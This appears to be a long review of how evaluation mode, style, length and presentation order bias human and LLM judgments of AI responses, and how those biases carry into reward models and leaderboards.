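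Bazerman and other colleagues later proposed a different explanation. People want equal treatment but think they should take the larger sum, and they are freer to act on what they want when they judge one settlement at a time. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain the results of the dispute study.

It is harder to apply to an experiment in which Hsee eliminated a preference reversal. He asked 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two CD changers. One held 5 CDs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 CDs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, and some also learned that distortion in most CD changers ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

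| | Better sound, 5 CDs | Worse sound, 20 CDs |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both, no range | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both, knew the range | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one, knew the range | $222 | $177 |

Giving students one sentence about the range had the same effect as showing them a second CD changer. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because Hsee changed only what the students knew. It also suggests that a rater with good reference points could notice much of what a comparison reveals without seeing a second response.

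### Differences that matter only in a comparison

Comparing can also give an attribute too much weight. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. They expect this distinction bias when options differ in degree, such as a large house and a larger one, but not when one is good and the other bad, such as an interesting job and a tedious one, because people notice that kind of difference without a comparison.

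In the first experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated from 1 to 9 how happy they would be. Some students rated four sales figures together, and the rest rated only one.

| | 0 sold | 80 sold | 160 sold | 240 sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated all four | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Rated one | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points to the ratings of students who saw all four sales figures and 0.7 to the ratings of students who saw one. Seeing all four also shrank the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, from 5.0 points to 1.7. Part of this pattern may come from the nine-point scale, because someone rating four outcomes on it has a reason to spread them out. But when Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grades, which students already know how to judge, the two sets of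 ratings were almost the same.

Another of their experiments comes closer to an annotator's job, because people chose on behalf of others. Fifty-five students in China decided whether other students would recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or recall a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. The researchers told the choosers to make the other students as happy as possible, and explained that those students would not know about the alternative.

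Even so, 65% chose the failure with the larger chocolate. Students given that option rated their experience −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, while those given the success with the smaller chocolate rated theirs 2.41. The choosers had expected the larger chocolate to be far more enjoyable, but the students who ate the chocolates enjoyed both sizes about equally. Students who chose for themselves made the same mistake just as often.

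Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online workers. They replicated the poem result. The second experiment used lists of pleasant or unpleasant words. In the original, students who compared the tasks overestimated how much more 25 words would affect someone's mood than 10 words would. In the replication, which had people copy and paste the words, those who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the difference.

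Anvari and colleagues describe the overall support for distinction bias as mixed. The result they confirmed was about imagined events, and they did not repeat the chocolate experiment. Distinction bias is therefore less certain for real experiences, which matter more when applying it to AI.

### Choosing favours the most important attribute

Having to choose can change how much weight people give each attribute, even when both options are visible throughout. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) describes two candidates for a production engineer job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A. In a task called matching, other people saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive.

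If someone answers that B would need a technical score of only 70 to equal A, the answer implies that B is the better candidate, because B's real score is 78. Typical answers did imply a preference for B. The researchers concluded that the most important attribute, here technical skill, counts for more in choosing than in matching, and they named this the prominence effect.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the prominence effect in judgments of how strongly people preferred an option as well as in choices. Results for ratings fell between those for choosing and matching. If the effect carries over to AI training, asking annotators whether a response is "slightly" or "much" better would not remove it. Annotators who regard accuracy as the main criterion would let a small advantage in accuracy outweigh a large advantage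 in clarity more often than their considered trade-off would justify, and a reward model would learn the exaggerated trade-off.

Evidence is mixed on whether the response scale matters once the evaluation mode is fixed. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004), people who saw gambles in pairs preferred the less variable ones, and people who saw them separately preferred the more variable ones. Both results held whether people chose a gamble or named a selling price. But Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which the scale alone reversed preferences among products shown together. People choosing a microwave favoured a $139 Goldstar, while people rating how likely they were to buy each one favoured a $179 Panasonic. Scoring two responses on a shared screen may therefore give different results from choosing between them.

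### Features that both options share

A comparison draws attention to what differs and away from what the options have in common. Among the known causes of poor predictions, Hsee and Zhang list the tendency to give too much weight to features that only one option has, citing work by Houston and Sherman on how shared features cancel out. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) treats this cancelling as a help to the judge. In its model, a choice between x and y becomes easier as this ratio rises:

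|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y),

where v is the value of an option and d measures how much the two options differ across all their features. Two responses that are identical except for one wrong number have a small d, so almost everyone picks the correct one. If two responses are equally far apart in value but also differ in structure and examples, d is larger and more people pick the worse one.

In the model, these errors are noise that favours neither option, but they still affect a learned reward. Suppose the chance of picking the better response is σ of the value gap divided by d, the dissimilarity between the responses. With a value gap of 1, the better response wins 88% of the time if d is 0.5 and 62% of the time if d is 2. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for similarity, so fitting it to those win rates would give reward gaps of 2.0 and 0.5. A reward model trained on such pairs would tend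 to exaggerate differences between similar responses.

A judge who only has to pick a winner can safely ignore features that both answers share, because those features add equally to both scores. But a judge who also has to notice mistakes may miss one that both answers make. If both wrongly say that boiling an egg for ten minutes gives a soft yolk, the judge may concentrate on which answer is friendlier and never check the time.

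People who annotate AI responses show some sign of this focus on differences. Bansal and colleagues collected explanations from their annotators for 50 pairs of responses. Those who compared responses wrote longer explanations than those who rated them, and analyzed the differences more. One called the rejected response "a bit unnatural" compared with the other, although both were decent answers. The two groups gave similar explanations for short, simple answers where one was right and the other wrong. These findings fit the evaluability hypothesis, but they don't show that the annotators overlooked shared errors.

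### When comparison corrects the error

In some studies, people who evaluate options separately place a higher value on one that is clearly worse. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students what they would pay for ice cream. One serving was 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup, and the other was 7 ounces in an overflowing 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces.

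Hsee found the same reversal with dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set offered more for the smaller set, even though a buyer could throw away the broken pieces in the larger set and still have more intact ones. People who saw both offered more for the larger set. In a third study, students who each saw only one gift judged a friend who gave them a $45 scarf more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat. The scarf was near the top of its store's price range and the coat was near the bottom.

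Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these studies and described the replication as mostly successful. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 conference talk on the project, reports that among its 403 participants, the error in separate evaluation appeared in all three studies. It was larger than in the original for the gifts (0.99 standard deviations against 0.70) and smaller for the ice cream (0.32 against 0.74) and the dinnerware (0.76 against 0.97). The evidence that joint evaluation corrects the error was weaker.

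Students can make a similar error when they rate teachers. In experiments that Hsee and colleagues mention, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who said little than to duller lecturers who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge delivery from a single lecture but don't know how much content to expect. He predicted that students who compared two lectures would give more weight to content. If he is right, rating chatbot answers one at a time could reward fluent answers whose lack of content would be clear in a comparison. Tone and length can also sway comparisons, so we can't conclude from this which method is less vulnerable to style.

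### Which mode to trust

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable and that the right one depends on the goal. Joint evaluation supplies more information, but it can give too much weight to features that barely affect anyone's experience, and the particular contrast between the options can distort a judgment. Separate evaluation can hide features that matter.

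An election study by Lowenthal shows why the extra information in a side-by-side view may not settle which way of judging is better. One candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who saw both voted for the first, while people who judged them separately rated the second higher. The comparison makes 5,000 jobs easier to appreciate, but it doesn't help a voter decide how much a conviction should count. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. When they do, neither way of judging reveals an existing preference.

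Hsee and Zhang advise people to evaluate options the way they will experience the one they choose, whether alone or alongside others. They tell of a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home, without the other pair to compare, he noticed only how the speakers looked and soon moved them to the basement. Hsee and Zhang would have had him listen to each pair in a separate room, with a tea break in between. They consider side-by-side comparison appropriate for choosing a party dress, since guests will compare it with other dresses. They also consider it appropriate for a college admissions officer, who wants to find the applicants with the most academic potential rather than to enjoy an experience.

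The loudspeaker argument depends on unnoticed differences in sound being harmless, so it doesn't extend to a wrong dose in a medical answer, which does harm whether or not the reader notices it. Hsee and colleagues likewise limit their case for separate evaluation to decisions that aim at a good experience. They think joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option.

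Developers of AI systems have both aims. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about facts, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. It recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the most suitable role for each. Developers could also choose the evaluation mode for each dimension, comparing responses side by side for accuracy and judging them one at a time for how pleasant they are to read.

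### Two responses for the annotator, one for the user

Annotators who make comparisons see two responses, while most chatbot users see one. Even data from real users often come from comparisons. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, draws on 6,858 votes by people who asked two unnamed models to build a website and then picked the better result. If distinction bias applies to these comparisons, annotators will reward improvements that users would not notice. This inference comes from studies of consumer goods and imagined events, and none of the experiments described here compares annotators' choices between two responses with the satisfaction of users who each saw only one.

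Suppose two responses are equal except that X contains an extra worked example and Y is easier to read. Annotators who compare them value the extra example at 2 and the readability at 1, while a user who sees only one response values the example at 0.5 and the readability at 1. X wins 73% of comparisons and the learned reward scores it 1 higher than Y, but the user would be happier with Y. As with a constant bonus for long responses, the comparison data contain no sign of this bias if annotators apply the same weights to every pair.

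The poem study suggests a second possible error. Moving from no sales to 80 accounted for 87% of the range in happiness when students rated one figure, but only 24% when they rated all four. A reward that followed the pattern from joint ratings would give too much credit for improving a good answer and too little for making a bad one acceptable. Hsee and Zhang also cite Willemsen and Keren's finding that negative features count for more in separate evaluation. An obvious flaw might therefore bother a user more than it bothers an annotator comparing two responses.

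Someone who has used several chatbots brings a frame of reference to each new answer, even when it appears alone, like the students who knew the range of distortion. Such a user may notice differences that a beginner would miss, and annotators' comparisons would then be a better guide to that user's experience.

Language models also respond to the evaluation mode. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated the emotional impact of gains and losses. When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, the ratings changed steeply near zero and flattened for larger amounts. When all the outcomes appeared in one prompt, the ratings rose almost in a straight line. When models had a memory of earlier outcomes, the results fell in between. The curves resemble those that Hsee and Zhang drew for people, so replacing human annotators with an LLM judge may not remove the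 effect, although the study didn't test ratings of response quality.

Success with evaluators may not carry over to users. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), automated and human evaluations of single replies favoured Carebot, a chatbot for young adults who care for relatives. But caregivers who talked to it about their own situations rated it no higher overall and more often found its replies too practical. Evaluation mode is only one possible reason for the difference. The caregivers judged whole conversations about their own problems, and the language model that wrote Carebot's training data was also the main judge in the offline evaluation.

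## How style and length sway comparisons of AI responses

Comparing two dictionaries helps shoppers notice that one has twice as many entries as the other. But a comparison may just as easily draw a judge's attention to a response's confident tone, which is no evidence that the answer is right. A property that can sway a judge despite being irrelevant to the stated criterion is called a distractor feature. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* whether distractor features affect LLM judges more when the judges compare responses than when they rate each one separately.

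### Restyling the losing response

The researchers used four open-weight judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They studied three distractor features: assertiveness, prolixity (wordy, complex language) and sycophancy (a flattering or very agreeable tone). Another language model rewrote responses to add one of these features and was told not to change the facts, even wrong ones. In one example, a chatbot had answered that 15 people got on a bus, when the correct number was 38. The assertive version began "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

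For the first experiment they took responses by six chatbots from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. A judge chose between two responses, the researchers restyled the loser, and the judge chose again. They did the same with ratings from 1 to 7, counting the higher-rated response as the winner. The restyled loser became the winner this often:

| Added to the losing response | Comparisons | Ratings |
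|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Prolixity | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Sycophancy | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges did no better than the smaller ones overall. Tripathi and colleagues point out that the experiment measures how often verdicts change, not how often they are right. They report no test with a neutral paraphrase, so some of the changes may come from rewording alone.

Each of the second dataset's 400 prompts combines a question (such as how to pay taxes) with three formatting rules that a program can check (such as using exactly three paragraphs). The researchers told the judges to consider only the rules and to ignore length. When two responses followed every rule, judges comparing them still favoured the restyled one. The larger judges were most susceptible to assertiveness, and the smaller ones often preferred prolixity.

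The researchers then gave the two large judges pairs in which one response followed all three rules and the other broke one, two or three. The judges usually identified the better response with both comparisons and ratings. When the worse response sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of ratings hardly changed.

Restyling could also move weak models up a ranking. The researchers ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, made the responses of the bottom three more assertive and ranked all six again. The weak models climbed considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on ratings. The ratings-based ranking was more stable but still poor, since it had put GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six, among the bottom three.

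### Robustness or coarseness

Ratings may have been less susceptible to the distractors partly because they barely differed from one response to another. When both responses followed every rule, their ratings were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparisons ended in a tie in only 2% to 7%. A tie was the correct verdict, so ratings did better on this test, but a judge who gave nearly every response the same score would also appear unaffected by style.

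Coarse ratings also make the flip rates hard to compare. With whole-number ratings, the winner starts at least one point ahead. If the winner has a 6 and restyling raises the loser from 5 to 6, they tie, which doesn't count as a flip. In pairwise comparisons, some winners may have been only barely ahead. Tripathi and colleagues describe their ratings as averages weighted by the probability the judge gives each number, which should rarely be identical. The many ties suggest that they rounded the averages or that the judges were nearly certain of a single number.

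Coarse scores can hide a preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models that judge the quality of recorded speech. SQ-LLM gave clips the same scores whether or not the researchers had made them louder, but in comparisons it preferred the louder clip 59% of the time, with ties counted as half. UniSRM gave a clip the same score in 86% of cases after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but in comparisons the clip with added silence won only 7% of the time.

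Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a similar gap with text. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, a judge gave the same verdict in 86% of its comparisons of a pair, although the two responses' average scores on a 10-point scale differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The comparisons may have exaggerated trivial differences, or the scores may have had too little room to show real differences, since both sets of responses averaged above 9. The order of the responses may also explain some of the consistency.

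The experiment with broken rules partly answers the objection about coarseness. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on

k × (Δq + b),

where Δq is the difference in quality, b is what the distractor is worth in the same units, and k is the sensitivity of the method. A coarse scale lowers k, which weakens the response to quality and style alike. The fair question is whether b differs between methods. If ratings were merely insensitive, they would have missed the broken rules as well as the assertive tone. Instead they usually detected the broken rules and were little affected by the tone, while in comparisons the tone often outweighed one or two broken rules. The value of b therefore does seem to be larger in comparisons.

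This test could still have missed a bias in the ratings smaller than the effect of one broken rule, and it covered only assertiveness, formatting rules and two judges. A test equally sensitive for both methods would vary quality in smaller steps until the restyled, worse response won half the time. Researchers could then measure b for each method as the difference in quality at that point. They would need unrounded scores, the same pairs for both methods and a neutral paraphrase as a control. They would also need judges to score responses side by side, because Tripathi and colleagues changed both what the judge saw and how it answered.

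### Pairs that look better than they are

One test in *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) largely avoided the problem of ties. Judges rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probabilities, so even a slight difference produced a winner. The test used 319 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine applications.

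They also tested judges against 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones:

| Judge | Misleading pairs: ratings | Misleading pairs: comparisons | Ordinary pairs: ratings | Ordinary pairs: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
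| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Ratings did better on the misleading pairs, and their coarseness can't explain why. Their lead shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to 2 with GPT-4o, and a 2-point lead is within the margin of error for 319 pairs. Comparisons did better on the ordinary pairs. Unwanted ties hurt the whole-number ratings there, but comparisons also led by 4 to 12 points on another set of 358 ordinary pairs, where the researchers again used weighted scores.

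The better method therefore depends on how often responses look better than they are. This may happen more often as training continues, because training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that only look good. A method that works best on ordinary pairs at the start could become the worse choice later.

Judges sometimes chose the worse response even after identifying its flaw. Jeong and colleagues had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the response it chose but had given that flaw too little weight.

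The paper's remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response in a separate prompt and then compare the two using both analyses. Across six judges, it raised accuracy on the misleading pairs by an average of about 11 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 24.48%. Another table lists a higher starting score for one judge, which would reduce the average gain to about 9 points.

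The researchers also had the judge write the two separate analyses while seeing both responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo then got 38% of the misleading pairs right, compared with 54% under PREPAIR, so judging each response in isolation mattered more than the format of the analysis. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from either version. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about 3 points each and made little difference to the other two judges. It also needs an extra model call for each response, though developers can reuse an analysis when the same response appears in another pair.

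### Assertiveness and human raters

Tripathi and colleagues say people show the same bias, citing *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). But that study collected separate judgments of each response, not choices between responses. Its workers saw two responses at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Other workers saw the same kind of display and marked whether each response contained errors of various types.

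Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. To test whether tone affected how well workers spotted errors, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed chatbots to answer cautiously or assertively. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive responses.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with the quality scores, at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher scores. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so some hesitant responses were less useful. The result for missed errors is more convincing because the researchers used their own error counts as the standard and excluded refusals.

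An assertive tone can therefore sway people who score responses too. The study can't show whether choosing a winner would make this worse, or whether seeing only one response at a time would help, because every worker saw two responses and none had to choose between them.

### Length and formatting in public rankings

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a large public leaderboard based on choices that people made during their own conversations with chatbots. A response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word.) People also tended to prefer richer formatting and responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with more careful thought.

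Leaderboards can adjust for such effects by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γφ).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, φ is the difference in style between their responses, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If A's responses are long enough that γφ is also 0.41, length accounts for A's whole lead and the two models' estimated strengths are equal.

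Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this method to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024). They measured length as the difference between two responses' lengths divided by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520. They also counted headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

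Scale AI found similar shifts among newer models. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3, an OpenAI model that often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

These adjustments can also remove credit that a model deserves. In the egg example, B is longer than A because it adds useful advice about cold water. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena gave the same warning when it later extended the method to how positive a response's tone is. A ranking adjusted for style is best read as an estimate of how models would rank if style differences were pure bias, and the unadjusted ranking as an estimate of what people chose. Neither leaderboard collected ratings, so neither can show how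 much of the effect comes from comparing responses.

### Newer judges

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of quality by writing pairs of responses with the same content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this for formatting and length, using five LLM judges. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges, including the same five. In the other columns, each score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer response minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no bias.

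| Judge | Formatting, same content | Length, same content | Length correlation, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small. None of their 21 judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (both released in early 2026), had a correlation above 0.011. But Soumik found a clear preference for longer responses in two or three of the same models, so the difference must lie in the tests. A raw correlation on ordinary pairs doesn't control for quality. If the longer responses in a dataset are often worse, a judge's tendency to choose better answers can cancel out its preference for length. Soumik's test is better suited to finding a bias, but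 it used only 50 length pairs, so the smaller scores could be due to chance.

The preference for formatting is larger and harder to dismiss. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Both studies used only comparisons, so they can't show whether ratings would reduce either bias.

Huo and colleagues tested both pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings on speech. In comparisons, five AI judges preferred a wordier sentence to a simpler one with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. Lengthening the simpler clip with silence or repetition didn't make it win, so the judges were responding to the wording rather than the duration. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length reduced its preference for the wordier sentence only from 70.1% to 69.5%. Scores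 given to single clips showed no consistent preference for wordier speech.

Some biases were stronger in ratings than in comparisons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated clips one at a time, it scored those with added silence about half a point higher out of ten, but it showed no clear preference when it compared them. UniSRM marked down angry speech when rating clips individually but not when comparing them. Developers who switch from comparisons to ratings may therefore replace one style bias with another.

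### What the reward learns from close pairs

Style has the most influence when two responses are about equally good and either choice is acceptable. But a reward model gives each response a single score that is used in every comparison, so a preference for style learned from these close pairs can also affect pairs where quality should decide.

Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset differ clearly in quality, and the judge picks the better response 95% of the time regardless of tone. In the other half, the responses are equally good, and the confident one wins 80% of the time. If confidence is unrelated to quality in these data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives about 3.5 points for a clear advantage in quality and 1.15 points for confidence. Confidence therefore earns about a third as much reward as a clear advantage in quality, even though the judge used it only to break ties.

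Best-of-n selection with this reward would choose a confident response over a better hesitant one if the gap in quality was less than a third of a clear difference. Fully optimized RLHF with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the confident response over an equally good hesitant one by about 100,000. A language model can also usually adopt a confident tone more easily than it can learn new facts.

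Hosking and colleagues found a possible sign of this in practice. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses got similar quality scores. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

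If raters gave equally good responses the same score, the reward model would not learn to favour confident ones. If the rating scale were too coarse, the model would also not learn to reward small improvements in quality. But if raters overlooked errors in confident responses, as Hosking's workers did, the reward would still favour confidence.

The handling of ties also changes how strong a preference for one style appears. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good responses, one confident and one hesitant, and declares 80 ties, prefers the confident response in 16 pairs and prefers the hesitant one in 4. Counting each tie as half a win gives the confident responses a win rate of 56% and a reward gap of 0.24. Discarding the ties, as Bansal and colleagues did, raises the win rate to 80% and the gap to 1.39, because only the pairs decided by style remain.

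## How the order of presentation biases a comparison

A response's position on the page can decide a comparison, even though position, unlike tone and length, is not a property of the response. Psychologists have known about order effects since the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner compared weights by lifting one after the other and found errors that depended on the order. The second of two equal weights often seems heavier, which psychologists call the time-order error.

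Shoppers show a similar effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by describing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

Annotators' explanations are a poor check for position bias. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

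The evidence that position sways people who compare chatbot responses is less clear. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred the first response in 43% of judgments and the second in 37%. But when the same annotators rated the responses one at a time, those that came first in the pairs also scored slightly higher, with 23% getting the top score compared with 16% of the others. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first responses were simply better. A small position bias could still explain part of the preference, and showing the same pairs in both orders would test for it more directly.

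### Position bias in LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three language models for this bias. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, so that neither answer had an advantage on average, and each model then judged the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% and it leaned toward the second answer instead, so much of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

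The best judges have improved a great deal since then, but others have not. In tests from early 2026, Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for one position was from one half. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts split about 69 to 31 between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125. Asking the same question again doesn't expose the bias. Qwen, the most biased judge, also had the highest test–retest reliability, at 0.992.

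Small tests can exaggerate the differences between judges. In Yagubyan's test of 29 questions, the response shown first won on 72% of the questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. Norman and colleagues tested both models on 2,391 pairs and found almost the same bias, 0.047 and 0.050.

Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which might have made some of them look worse. But *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of models deciding legal disputes, found position effects in reasoning models too. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the first party and Claude Haiku 4.5 the second. Swapping the parties reversed 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outcomes, although its overall lean toward the second party was small enough to be chance. Order can affect a judge's decisions even when its average lean is small, because reversals in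 opposite directions can cancel out.

Judges sometimes reverse a verdict after an order swap only because they are inconsistent. To measure this, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested how often models that judge edited images reversed their verdicts when the order was swapped and when the same comparison was repeated unchanged. Qwen 3.5 did so on 60.9% of pairs after a swap and 10.5% after a repeat, so the order caused most of the reversals that followed a swap.

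Among newer text judges, GPT-6 Astra is very stable when the order of the answers is swapped. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had each of their LLM judges compare 1,850 pairs in both orders, and GPT-6 Astra's verdicts changed least. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with one objectively correct answer each, its accuracy differed by less than a point between having the correct answer first and having it second. The difference was 6.4 points for JEV, a very cheap judge that returns probabilities but no text.

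### Close pairs and long lists

Order matters most when two responses are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts often changed when the order was swapped if the responses' scores were within a point of each other, but were fairly stable if the scores differed by at least three points. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites a later study by Shi and colleagues with the same result.

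How close a pair looks also depends on the judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of ordinary MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. They were also the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, so its pairs may not have looked close to them.

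Swapping the order of a pair can expose an unreliable verdict, but a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, on pairs where the swap left the verdict unchanged, four judges matched the JudgeBench reference only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where the swap changed the verdict, they matched it 47% to 51% of the time, which is almost inevitable because one of the two conflicting verdicts must be right and the other wrong.

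Position bias also affects listwise rankings. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that rearranging the input changed both the rankings and the pairwise preferences they implied, and that spreading items more evenly across the output positions did not necessarily fix this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that position bias was greatest when the judge was asked for the list directly and smallest with a method that used an intermediate step.

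The evidence that order biases judgments of lists is stronger than the evidence that this bias grows steadily with list length. Longer lists do make the bias harder to correct, because two responses have only two orders, while nine have 362,880. Nine rotations are enough to put each response in each position once, but they don't balance which responses appear next to each other.

### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

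In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include an order effect. In its simplest form, the model is

logit P(first wins) = r_first − r_second + δ,

where logit p means log(p / (1 − p)). A positive δ favours the first response and a negative δ the second. When Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fitted this model to more than 300,000 judgments by 21 LLM judges, δ varied between judges in both size and sign.

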